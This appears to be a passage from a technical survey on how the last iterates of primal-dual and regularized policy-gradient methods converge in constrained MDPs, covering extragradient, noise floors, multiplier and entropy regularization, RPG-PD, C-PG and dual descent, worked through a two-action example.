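Extragradient's last iterate converges more slowly than its average. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for the last iterate, measured by either the size of the gradient or the duality gap. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes 100 times as many steps, compared with 10 times for the average. They assumed that strategies are unconstrained and that the Jacobian of the gradients changes smoothly. Gorbunov and colleagues removed both assumptions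 for the optimistic gradient, using a proof they found with a computer's help. Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, proved the same rate for both methods under any convex constraints. They track the tangent residual, which is the size of the gradient after removing the part that pushes against the constraints, and show that it never increases under extragradient.

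A CMDP in occupancy form is bilinear, so both a linear rate and a $1/\sqrt T$ rate apply to it. The linear rate eventually gives the tighter bound, but how soon depends on the problem, and for any fixed number of steps there is a problem on which it doesn't yet do so.

The two-action example shows how to build one. Give it coupling strength $\sigma$ in place of 1, and let $D$ be the initial distance. Extragradient then shrinks the distance by a factor of about $e^{-\eta^2\sigma^2/2}$ per step, and the gradient is $\sigma$ times the distance. After $T$ steps its size is about

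$$\sigma D\,e^{-T\eta^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The error decays quickly along strongly coupled directions, and the gradient is small from the start along very weakly coupled ones. After $T$ steps, the gradient is largest at the intermediate coupling $\sigma=1/(\eta\sqrt T)$, where it still has size $0.61\,D/(\eta\sqrt T)$.

The calculation differs for the average because rotating iterates largely cancel when summed. They turn by an angle of about $\eta\sigma$ per step, so their average has size at most about $2D/(\eta\sigma T)$. Multiplying by $\sigma$ gives a gradient of size at most about $2D/(\eta T)$, regardless of the coupling.

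With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the worst coupling is 0.1. The last iterate is still at 61% of its initial distance from the solution, while the average is within 2% of that distance. In a CMDP, a coupling this weak could come from a constraint that the policy barely affects, for example if action B gives a utility of 0.1 instead of 1 and the threshold is 0.05. With one such constraint, measuring utility in smaller units restores a coupling of 1. With several constraints that interact, rescaling each one separately may not be enough.

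Golowich and colleagues prove that no method that applies the same linear map to the current iterate at every step, as extragradient does, can do better. The two-variable game shows why. A fixed update with real coefficients affects clockwise and anticlockwise rotation equally, so its squared growth factor is an even function of $\sigma$. The factor is 1 at $\sigma=0$, where the players have no gradient, and from there it can fall only in proportion to $\sigma^2$, whereas the average benefits in proportion to $\sigma$. The bound excludes averaging, which does converge faster, and leaves open whether methods that restart or change their steps over time can do better.

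### Noisy gradients

The discussion so far assumes exact gradients. In reinforcement learning, both players estimate their gradients from sampled episodes, and the estimation error weakens the last-iterate guarantee more than it would in ordinary minimization.

Let each player's gradient in the example have an independent error with variance $s^2$, and let extragradient use the same draw for the trial step and the actual one. The expected squared distance after a step is then

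$$(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x^2+y^2)+2\eta^2(1+\eta^2)s^2.$$

The inward pull and the added noise are both of order $\eta^2$. They balance when the squared distance is $2s^2(1+\eta^2)/(1-\eta^2)$, which is close to $2s^2$ for any small step size. Reducing an already small step size therefore slows the approach and brings the iterates hardly any closer to the solution. Smaller steps do lead closer when a single player minimizes a curved function, because the pull is then of order $\eta$ while the noise is of order $\eta^2$. The optimistic gradient levels off at almost the same squared distance for small $\eta$, because its inward pull is equally weak.

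If the agent plays 25 one-step episodes per update near $p=1/2$, the estimated utility has a standard error of 0.1. With an equally noisy policy gradient, $p$ eventually fluctuates with a typical error of 0.1, the same as the error at the starting point $p=0.6$. Using four times as many episodes per update would halve the error, but a smaller step size would not reduce it noticeably.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games*, prove more generally that with a suitable constant step size, the last iterate approaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium at a linear rate and then stays there on average. They also extend a lower bound by Hsieh and colleagues, which implies that no schedule of shrinking steps solves the problem in general.

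Using the same sample for both steps matters when the coupling itself is noisy. Suppose the estimated coupling has mean 1 and variance $v$. For small $\eta$, the squared distance changes by a factor of about $1-\eta^2(1+v)$ with a shared sample and $1-\eta^2(1-v)$ with independent ones, so independent samples make the method diverge if $v>1$. Li and colleagues note that a sample can easily be reused in most machine-learning applications. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the trial policy would generate different episodes. Replaying the same random numbers in a simulator, or reweighting for the changed action probabilities, could only partly correct for this difference.

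They fix this by averaging the iterates. In the example, the error of the average over $K$ steps nearly equals the average of the noise, so its expected squared distance from the solution is about $2s^2/K$. With $s=0.1$, the average after 10,000 steps is typically off by 0.0014, while the last iterate is typically off by 0.14.

With plain averaging, the effect of a bad starting point fades slowly, so Li and colleagues also restart the method from its own average at scheduled times. Without noise, they restart about once per cycle. At $\eta=0.1$, averaging extragradient over one 62-step cycle reduces the distance to the solution to 4.3% of its initial value. The last iterate would need about 630 steps to get that close. With several constraints, extragradient damps the strongly coupled pairs while averaging cancels the slow rotation of the weakly coupled ones. Restarting reduces the dependence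 on the condition number from $\kappa$ to $\sqrt\kappa$, which matches the lower bound for first-order methods on bilinear games. However, choosing the restart times requires knowing the weakest coupling.

Li and colleagues tested this on random bilinear games with 100 variables per player. Plain stochastic extragradient stalled at the same distance from the equilibrium for four step sizes between 0.0025 and 0.01, but got closer when they reduced the noise. Both averaged versions kept converging, and the one with restarts converged faster. These results agree with the theory, but the games were synthetic and had no constraints on the strategies, so the experiments didn't test the theory on policies.

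*Optimal Extragradient-Based Stochastic Bilinearly-Coupled Saddle-Point Optimization* (Du, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) combines extragradient, acceleration and restarts. On bilinear games, the number of steps has one term of order $\sqrt\kappa$, up to a logarithm, and a noise term of order $s^2/(\sigma_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$. The noise term dominates for accurate solutions, and a better optimizer can't remove it. The remaining options are to collect more episodes or reduce the variance of the estimates.

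These repairs also reintroduce the averaging that extragradient was supposed to avoid. Restarting makes the average the next iterate, but the theorem applies only to averages taken in coordinates where the game is bilinear, which here are occupancy measures rather than network weights.

Instead of averaging, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) keep the last iterate and make the trial step larger than the actual step. If the trial step has size $\gamma$, each update shrinks the squared distance by a fraction of about $2\eta\gamma-\eta^2$, while the noise adds only about $2\eta^2s^2$. The floor therefore shrinks with the ratio $\eta/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, the typical distance falls from 0.14 to 0.033, but halving an initial error takes about 730 steps instead of 139. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this method converged more slowly than either form of averaging.

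## Regularizing the policy and the multiplier

Unlike extragradient and optimistic methods, which change the update rule, regularization keeps plain gradient steps and changes the Lagrangian by adding terms that give it curvature. The steps then point partly towards the saddle point, so the oscillation decays. However, the added terms also move the saddle point, usually to a policy that violates the constraint.

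### A multiplier that leaks

Add the term $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2$ to the Lagrangian of the two-action example, with a small $\tau>0$. The policy step stays the same, and the multiplier step becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t+\eta\,(p_t-\tfrac12).$$

Without the new term, $\lambda$ is a running sum of past violations. With it, $\lambda$ also loses a fraction $\eta\tau$ of its value at every step, so only a constant violation can hold it steady. The policy stops changing only when $\lambda=1$, and keeping $\lambda$ at 1 requires a violation of $\tau$, so the resting point is $p=1/2+\tau$. In general, the violation at rest is $\tau$ times the multiplier.

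If $x$ and $y$ now measure the distance from this new resting point, the simultaneous update is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)y_t+\eta x_t.$$

For $\tau<2$ the eigenvalues are a complex pair, so their squared magnitude equals the determinant, $1-\eta\tau+\eta^2$. The $\eta^2$ term is the outward drift, and the $-\eta\tau$ term comes from the leak and counteracts it. The iterates converge only if $\eta<\tau$, and they converge fastest at $\eta=\tau/2$.

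At $\tau=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, the squared factor is 0.99 and the distance halves every 138 steps, about as fast as extragradient. But $p$ settles at 0.7, which violates the constraint by 0.2. In the run that starts at $p=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$, the first step lowers $\lambda$ to 0.99 even though the policy violates the constraint by 0.1, because the regularization term subtracts twice as much as the violation adds.

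| $\tau$ | Violation at rest | Steps to halve the distance, simultaneous at $\eta=\tau/2$ | The same, alternating at $\eta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 138 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 554 | 27 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 13,900 | 138 |

With simultaneous updates, making the violation ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps, because both $\tau$ and the largest safe step size shrink. Alternating the updates removes the outward drift, so the squared contraction factor is $1-\eta\tau$ and the step size no longer has to shrink with $\tau$. The same reduction then takes only about ten times as many steps.

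### Tightening the threshold

Since the violation at rest is predictable, a developer can cancel it in advance. Raising the utility threshold from $1/2$ to $1/2+\tau$ moves the algorithm's resting point from $p=1/2+\tau$ back to $p=1/2$ without changing the damping. At $\tau=0.2$, the threshold becomes 0.7 and the algorithm falls short of it by 0.2, which gives exactly the utility of 0.5 that the original problem required.

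The constraint should be tightened by $\tau\lambda^\star$, but $\lambda^\star$ is unknown at the start. The general bound $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ on the multiplier equals 2 in the example, twice the true value. Tightening by $0.4$ instead of $0.2$ gives $p=0.3$, which satisfies the original constraint but gives up 40% of the attainable reward. Some policy must also satisfy the tightened constraint, so a problem with a small Slater margin $\xi$ allows only a little tightening, yet it can require a lot because its multiplier can be large.

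### What entropy adds

The usual regularized Lagrangian has a second term, the policy's entropy:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big),\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big(\sum_{t=0}^\infty-\gamma^t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

Entropy is largest when the policy chooses uniformly at random. Its effect on the multiplicative update is easiest to read in the log-odds $z=\ln(p/(1-p))$, which in the example follow

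$$z_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)z_t+\eta(1-\lambda_t).$$

Regularization pulls the policy's log-odds towards zero, where both actions are equally likely, at the same rate as it pulls the multiplier towards zero. At $\tau=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, the distance to the resting point halves every 36 steps once the iterates are close to it. With multiplicative steps and only the multiplier regularized, halving the distance would take 77 steps.

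The two terms introduce different errors. With entropy alone, the policy would still converge to one that satisfies the constraint, because a multiplier without a leak keeps moving until the violation is zero. If the utility threshold is 0.8, for example, $p$ still converges to 0.2, and only the multiplier's limit changes, from 1 to 1.28. Entropy does reduce reward in states where one action is clearly better, because the policy keeps choosing the other. If two actions in the last step of an episode differ by 0.1 in combined reward, the policy at $\tau=0.2$ still picks the worse one 38% of the time. The total loss is at most $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$.

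With both terms the example rests at $p=0.671$ and $\lambda=0.857$. The violation is a little smaller than before because the multiplier is.

Entropy also makes the solution unique. If a CMDP has two identical copies of action A, the leak in $\lambda$ fixes their combined probability but not how it is split between them. Convergence proofs that measure the distance to a single point require this uniqueness.

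### RPG-PD

Ding and colleagues (2023) turned this into an algorithm for CMDPs, the regularized policy gradient primal-dual method (RPG-PD). Both players move at once and use the same constant step size. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of reward, plus $\lambda_t$ times utility, minus $\tau\ln\pi_t$, for an agent that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follows $\pi_t$. The updates are

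$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a)-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\},$$

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathcal P_\Lambda\big((1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t-\eta\,(V_u^{\pi_t}(\rho)-b)\big).$$

The policy update is a natural policy gradient step in which the maximization runs only over policies that give every action a probability of at least $\epsilon_0/|A|$. This restriction keeps $Q_t$ bounded, because the bonus $-\tau\ln\pi_t$ would otherwise grow without limit as an action's probability went to zero.

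Progress towards the regularized saddle point $(\pi_\tau^\star,\lambda_\tau^\star)$ is measurable with a potential that combines the two players' errors:

$$\Phi_t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\rho^{\pi^\star_\tau}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\tau^\star(\cdot\mid s),\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\tfrac12(\lambda_\tau^\star-\lambda_t)^2.$$

Here the weight $d_\rho^{\pi^\star_\tau}(s)$ is how often the regularized solution visits state $s$. The performance difference lemma expresses the gap in value between two policies as a sum of one policy's advantages, weighted by how often the other policy visits each state. With these weights, the progress made in each state adds up to an exact difference in $L_\tau$, even though $L_\tau$ isn't concave in the policy.

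Write $K_t$ for the policy part of $\Phi_t$ and $Y_t$ for the multiplier part. One round gives

$$K_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)K_t-\eta\big(L_\tau(\pi_\tau^\star,\lambda_t)-L_\tau(\pi_t,\lambda_t)\big)+O(\eta^2),$$

$$Y_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)Y_t-\eta\big(L_\tau(\pi_t,\lambda_t)-L_\tau(\pi_t,\lambda_\tau^\star)\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

In the first line, the contraction comes from the entropy bonus, which is worth $\tau K_t$ more to $\pi_\tau^\star$ when the bonus uses $\pi_t$'s probabilities instead of its own. In the second it comes from the quadratic term. Adding the lines cancels $L_\tau(\pi_t,\lambda_t)$ and leaves $L_\tau(\pi_\tau^\star,\lambda_t)-L_\tau(\pi_t,\lambda_\tau^\star)$, which is never negative at a saddle point. So $\Phi_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\Phi_t+O(\eta^2)$. Repeating this over many rounds gives the theorem of Ding and colleagues,

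$$\Phi_{t+1}\le e^{-\eta\tau t}\,\Phi_1+\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,C^2,$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, $\xi$ and, only logarithmically, on $|A|$ and $\epsilon_0$. The number of states doesn't appear.

The first term decays geometrically at rate $\eta\tau$, and the second is a floor. A KL divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ allows a difference of order $\varepsilon$ in the action probabilities, so keeping the errors in reward and violation to order $\varepsilon$ requires a floor $\eta/\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$. Ding and colleagues set $\tau$ to order $\varepsilon^2$, so $\eta$ must be of order $\varepsilon^4$, and the decay takes about $1/(\eta\tau)=1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds, up to logarithms. After that, every iterate is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. Tightening the threshold slightly removes the remaining violation, and Ding and colleagues prove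 that this lowers the reward by at most $\varepsilon$.

### Several constraints and an unknown CMDP

The proof covered only one constraint and assumed exact values. Müller and colleagues (2024) addressed both limitations for episodes of a fixed length $H$.

The first step is to drop the restriction on action probabilities. The bonus $-\ln\pi$ is unbounded, but an agent rarely takes the actions for which it is large, and $\pi(\ln\pi)^2$ never exceeds $4/e^2\approx0.54$. A proof that weights the squared values by the policy's probabilities therefore still works. Without the restriction, the policy update is a multiplication and doesn't require solving a convex program in every round.

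With several constraints, a violation of one can hide behind a surplus in another when the Lagrangian adds them up. Müller and colleagues let every multiplier range up to a large cap $\lambda_{\max}$. At the saddle point, the multiplier player can't gain by putting the whole weight $\lambda_{\max}$ on one violated constraint. That limits $\lambda_{\max}$ times the violation to a constant plus a regularization term, so the violation is at most of order $1/\lambda_{\max}+\tau\lambda_{\max}$, on top of the error from $\Phi$. Keeping both terms below $\varepsilon$ takes $\lambda_{\max}$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$. The larger multipliers raise the floor to $\eta\lambda_{\max}^2/\tau$, which is why the step size has to be as small as $\varepsilon^6$. (With these settings, $1/(\eta\tau)$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so the paper's own bounds seem to need fewer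 than the $\varepsilon^{-10}$ rounds in its theorem.)

In an unknown CMDP, the agent has to estimate the rewards, utilities and transitions from the episodes it plays. Before each episode, it averages its past observations and gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. Poorly explored actions then look better than they probably are, which draws the policy towards them. The entropy term also needs a bonus, because future entropy depends on which states the agent visits next, and its transition estimates may be wrong. The agent then evaluates its policy in this optimistic model, takes one regularized step for each player, and plays the policy for one episode.

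The resulting strong regret, $K^{13/14}$ after $K$ episodes, comes from balancing several error terms. Müller and colleagues set $\tau=K^{-1/7}$, a step size proportional to $K^{-5/7}$ and a cap proportional to $K^{1/14}$. Both parts of the bias, $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ and $1/\lambda_{\max}$, are then of order $K^{-1/14}$ per episode, and so is the error from learning the model. The initial phase lasts about $1/(\eta\tau)=K^{6/7}$ episodes, and the analysis bounds the error in each only by the cap, so this phase also contributes $K^{13/14}$ in total. Changing any one setting to reduce one term would increase another.

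### C-PG and the quadratic penalty

The two-action example needed regularization only in the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for C-PG, an algorithm that also regularizes only the multipliers. C-PG minimizes a cost $J_0$ while keeping other costs $J_i$ below limits $b_i$, and it alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers. It handles several constraints and continuous states and actions.

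Without an entropy term, the best multipliers for a given policy have a closed form, $\lambda_i=[J_i-b_i]_+/\tau$. Substituting them into the Lagrangian shows what the policy is really minimizing:

$$J_0+\frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_i\big[J_i-b_i\big]_+^2.$$

This is the classical quadratic penalty method, which penalizes a violation in proportion to its square. Small violations add little to the objective, so some violation remains at the minimizer. With exact gradients, C-PG is gradient descent on this penalized objective, because Montenegro and colleagues use a step size of $1/\tau$ for the multipliers. A single step then takes the multipliers exactly to the closed form above, regardless of their previous values.

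In the two-action example with $\tau=0.2$ and a policy step of the same size, a run from $p=0$ goes through 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and stops at 0.7. There is no cycle because a violation acts on the policy immediately. (C-PG's theory makes the multiplier the fast player, the reverse of common practice.)

The proof tracks a potential that combines how far the policy is from minimizing the penalized cost and how far the multipliers are from their best response. When the potential is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected reward gap is at most $\varepsilon+\tfrac\tau2\|\lambda^\star\|^2$ and each expected violation is at most $4\varepsilon+\tau\|\lambda^\star\|$. In the example, the second bound approaches $\tau$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, which matches the actual violation.

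The policy needs an assumption in place of the missing entropy. Under gradient domination, for some $\psi$ between 1 and 2 and constants $\alpha>0$ and $\beta\ge0$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta L\|^\psi\ge\alpha\times(\text{distance of }L\text{ from its best value at this }\lambda)-\beta,$$

for every policy in the class and every allowed $\lambda$. In words, the gradient vanishes only where the policy is already close to a best response, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a bad policy. The error $\beta$ allows for policy classes that are not expressive enough.

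With $p$ itself as the parameter, the example satisfies the condition for $\psi=1$, because the slope is $|1-\lambda|$ and the possible gain is at most $|1-\lambda|$. The condition fails for $\psi=2$ with $\beta=0$, because near $\lambda=1$ the squared slope is much smaller than the possible gain. With a one-weight softmax policy, the gradient has an extra factor $p(1-p)$, so $\alpha$ is only about as large as the smallest probability that the parameters allow. If the weight may range between $-5$ and $5$, $\alpha$ is about 0.007. Montenegro and colleagues cite results that tabular softmax policies satisfy the $\psi=1$ condition, but $\alpha$ can be very small.

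In each round the potential falls by an amount proportional to $\tau$ times its own value raised to the power $2/\psi$. For $\psi=2$ that is geometric decay, and for $\psi=1$ the potential falls like $1/(\tau k)$ after $k$ rounds. With $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$, exact gradients need about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ rounds in the first case and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in the second. Estimated gradients need about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples. Much of this increase comes from the multipliers, which may grow as large as $1/\tau$ and amplify the noise in the policy gradient. (The printed theorem has a larger exponent for exact gradients than the paper's summary table. The recursion in the proof supports the table.)

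Taking turns also takes more data, because updating the multipliers requires constraint values for the new policy. The practical versions of C-PG therefore split each batch of episodes in two. They use the first half to update the policy, then run the new policy to generate the second half, which they use to update the multipliers.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to deterministic policies. The agent explores with random noise during training and switches it off for deployment. Requiring a deterministic policy is less restrictive when actions are continuous. If the agent in the example could choose any number $a$ between 0 and 1 for a reward of $a$ and a utility of $1-a$, then always choosing $1/2$ would be optimal, and the agent would not need to randomize. An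 earlier method for the same setting, D-PGPD, regularizes both players and learns a deterministic policy directly, but Montenegro and colleagues report that its sample-based version needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-18}$ samples.

### General policy classes

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, again use the regularized Lagrangian with both terms and allow any sufficiently smooth policy class, including neural networks. Their algorithm, PDR-ANPG, takes the same two steps as RPG-PD but has to estimate the natural gradient from samples.

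The algorithm estimates the natural gradient by regression, since this gradient is the set of weights that best predicts each action's advantage from the derivatives of $\ln\pi_\theta$. An inner loop fits the weights with accelerated stochastic gradient descent and averages the second half of its iterates. The average error of the fit shrinks exponentially with the length of the loop, so a short loop is enough.

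The entropy bonus again makes estimation difficult, because $-\ln\pi$ can be very large for a single sampled action. PDR-ANPG therefore samples a state and estimates the advantage of every action there, weighting each one by its probability. The variance then stays finite because $\pi(\ln\pi)^2$ is bounded, but the method has to simulate an extra trajectory for every available action.

Let $\epsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}$ be the squared error that remains when the policy class can't represent the advantages exactly. If it is zero, the last iterate reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples. Otherwise the final error is of order $\varepsilon+\epsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}^{1/6}$, so a squared error of one in a million still allows a final error of order 0.1. The sixth root arises because weak regularization amplifies approximation errors. These errors add a floor of $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}/\tau$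 to the potential, while regularization adds a bias of order $\tau$, and the best compromise is $\tau=\epsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}^{1/6}$. RPG-PD's extension to policies built on linear features is also sensitive to approximation errors, which must be of order $\varepsilon^8$ to guarantee accuracy $\varepsilon$.

Mondal and Aggarwal also obtain a count of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples for fixed $\epsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}>0$ and small $\varepsilon$. In that range the sixth root dominates the error, which no longer falls with $\varepsilon$, so this count doesn't mean that a worse policy class learns faster.

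The analysis also assumes that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters, stay above some $\mu_F>0$ for every parameter setting. This is questionable because CMDP solutions are deterministic in nearly every state. For a single softmax weight in the example, the matrix is the number $p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. With entropy regularization, the probability of an action that is worse by $\Delta$ is roughly $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, so a policy class flexible enough to get near the solution may have a $\mu_F$ that shrinks exponentially in $1/\tau$. The $\varepsilon^{-4}$ bound omits this dependence because it treats $\mu_F$ as a constant.

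### Where the slow rates come from

RPG-PD's bound of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rounds is pessimistic. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, RPG-PD sets $\tau=0.01$ and $\eta=0.0001$, up to constants, and the initial potential takes a million rounds to fall by a factor of $e$. In the example with only the multiplier regularized, with $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the violation is 0.1 at the resting point, and the distance to that point falls by a factor of $e$ every 800 rounds.

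Part of the difference is the choice of $\tau$. The regularized Lagrangian is quadratic in each multiplier, so if $\lambda_i$ is below its cap at the saddle point, setting the derivative to zero shows that constraint $i$ is violated by exactly $\tau\lambda_i$, or not at all if $\lambda_i=0$. Comparing the saddle-point policy with a strictly feasible one bounds every $\lambda_i$ by $(1+\tau\ln|A|)/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the smallest margin. The bias is therefore of order $\tau$, so $\tau$ can be of order $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. With $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^3$, the potential argument then gives $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds. Mondal and Aggarwal make this choice, which accounts for their better rate.

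That calculation does not depend on having only one constraint. A fixed cap of twice $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ is enough when $\tau\ln|A|<1$, so the cap that grows as $1/\varepsilon$ in Müller and colleagues' analysis looks unnecessary. With a fixed cap, the same accounting would reduce their number of rounds to about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and their regret exponent from $13/14$ to $7/8$. They themselves suspect that their analysis is loose.

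When gradients are exact, the floor $\eta/\tau$ is a second reason the bound is loose. The proof bounds the $O(\eta^2)$ error by a constant, but in the example this error shrinks as the iterates approach the resting point, so there is no floor. The step size can then be of order $\tau$, which gives $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds, or $\varepsilon^{-1}$ with alternating steps.

With sampled gradients the floor is real. Suppose again that each player's gradient has an independent error with variance $s^2$. In the example with only the multiplier regularized, the expected squared distance from the resting point levels off at about

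$$\frac{2s^2\eta}{\tau-\eta}.$$

Extragradient levelled off at $2s^2$ no matter how small its steps were. With regularization, the inward pull is of order $\eta\tau$ while the noise is of order $\eta^2$, so smaller steps help. With $s=0.1$ and $\tau=0.2$, lowering $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the typical distance from 0.14 to about 0.03. This is an advantage in reinforcement learning, where gradients are noisy.

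The formula also shows that a better proof could not improve PDR-ANPG's exponent for this update. A squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ needs $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^2\tau$, and the decay then takes $1/(\eta\tau)=1/(\varepsilon^2\tau^2)$ rounds. With $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$, that is again $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The known lower bound for CMDPs, which Mondal and Aggarwal cite, is $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The example would reach it if $\tau$ could stay fixed while the accuracy improved, which requires another way to remove the bias.

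### What a fixed τ optimizes

In practice, a developer sets $\tau$ once. Ding and colleagues (2023) ran RPG-PD with $\tau=0.08$ and $\eta=0.1$, which damped the oscillation. The ratio $\eta/\tau$ was 1.25, so the floor in their theorem was too high to give a useful guarantee for this run.

A fixed $\tau$ changes the problem by replacing the constraint with a soft penalty and adding a reward for randomness. How much it changes the problem depends on the units. Suppose action A has reward 10 instead of 1. The optimal policy is still $p=1/2$, and only $\lambda^\star$ changes, to 10. With $\tau=0.2$ in the multiplier and no entropy term, holding $\lambda$ at 10 would require a violation of 2, but even always playing A violates the constraint by only $1/2$. The multiplier therefore stalls at $0.5/0.2=2.5$, which is too low to make B attractive, so the policy plays A forever and the learning curves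 look stable despite the violation.

Once training has settled, the remaining violation should be close to $\tau$ times the multiplier. If it is, more training won't reduce it.

Tightening the threshold by $\tau\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ is a guess at the right multiplier, has the same effect as replacing $\tfrac\tau2\lambda^2$ with $\tfrac\tau2(\lambda-\bar\lambda)^2$, since the resulting objectives differ only by a constant. The multiplier then decays towards $\bar\lambda$ instead of zero, and the violation once it settles is $\tau(\lambda-\bar\lambda)$. In the example without entropy, the first regularized run ends with the wrong policy but the right multiplier, $\lambda=1$. Setting $\bar\lambda=1$ and continuing brings $p$ back to $1/2$ with $\tau$ still at 0.2. Repeating this whenever the multiplier settles is a proximal point method for the multiplier, and in the example one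 repetition is enough. With entropy, the multiplier is also slightly off, but updating $\bar\lambda$ until it equals $\lambda$ still removes the violation. The entropy term continues to lower the reward until its own weight is reduced.

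## Solving for the policy before moving the multiplier

Common advice for constrained training is to let the policy learn much faster than the multiplier. In the limit, the policy reaches its best response before each multiplier step, and the method becomes dual descent. The multiplier then moves down the slope of the dual function $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$.

In the two-action example, dual descent removes the circling but not the oscillation, because the best response jumps between "always A" and "always B" as $\lambda$ crosses 1. With a multiplier step of size $\beta$, $\lambda$ ends up within $\beta/2$ of 1, so a plot of $\lambda$ would look nearly converged even though the policy keeps switching.

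### Smoothing the best response

The advice works if the best response changes gradually with $\lambda$, and an entropy bonus makes it do so. With weight $\tau$ on the entropy, the best response in the example is unique:

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=0.1$, $p$ falls from 0.73 at $\lambda=0.9$ to 0.27 at $\lambda=1.1$. The V-shaped dual function now has a rounded bottom, with curvature of at most $1/(4\tau)$. Near the solution, each multiplier step multiplies the error in $\lambda$ by $1-\beta/(4\tau)$. With $\tau=\beta=0.1$ the error halves every 2.4 steps, compared with 139 for extragradient at the same step size. (Each step includes a full solve for the policy, which is trivial in this example but may take a long time in a large problem.)

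The jumps return if the multiplier step is too large. When $\beta$ exceeds $8\tau$, each step overshoots by more than the original error, and the run settles into a cycle of two policies. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.01$, $p$ alternates between about 0.14 and 0.86. Reducing the entropy bonus to recover lost reward therefore also requires a smaller multiplier step.

*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) extended this idea to CMDPs with many states. The analysis requires every policy to visit every state with a discounted frequency of at least $d>0$, which holds if an episode can start in any state. Under this coverage assumption, deviating from the best response lowers $L$ by an amount proportional to $\tau d$ times the squared difference between the policies. The best response is therefore unique, and the slope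 of the dual function changes at a rate of at most order $1/(\tau d)$.

The policy's errors can be much larger than the error in the dual value. If the dual value is within $\Delta$ of its minimum, the errors in reward and utility can be of order $\sqrt{\Delta/\tau}$. In the example, the error in $p$ is about $\sqrt{\Delta/(2\tau)}$, so with $\tau=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.0001$, the constraint violation can still be 0.07.

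This conversion determines the rate. Ordinary gradient descent reduces the dual gap to about $1/(\tau T)$ after $T$ multiplier steps, which leaves a policy error of $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$. The entropy bonus lowers the reward by order $\tau$, so accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$ and about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps. Ying and colleagues use Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which reduces the dual gap to about $1/(\tau T^2)$ and the number of steps to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Their inner loop finds each best response with natural policy gradient steps, which converge geometrically when the objective includes entropy and so add only a logarithmic factor.

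With a single constraint, bisection is faster still. The dual function is convex, so the sign of the constraint surplus at any $\lambda$ shows whether $\lambda^\star$ lies above or below it. If $\lambda^\star$ lies between 0 and 2, thirteen halvings locate it to within 0.00025. At $\tau=0.01$, the policy in a two-action problem like the example is then within 0.01 of the regularized solution. Bisection doesn't extend directly to several constraints. According to Lu and colleagues, Gladin and colleagues (2023) obtained a logarithmic rate for that case, but it applies only when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

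### Doing without coverage

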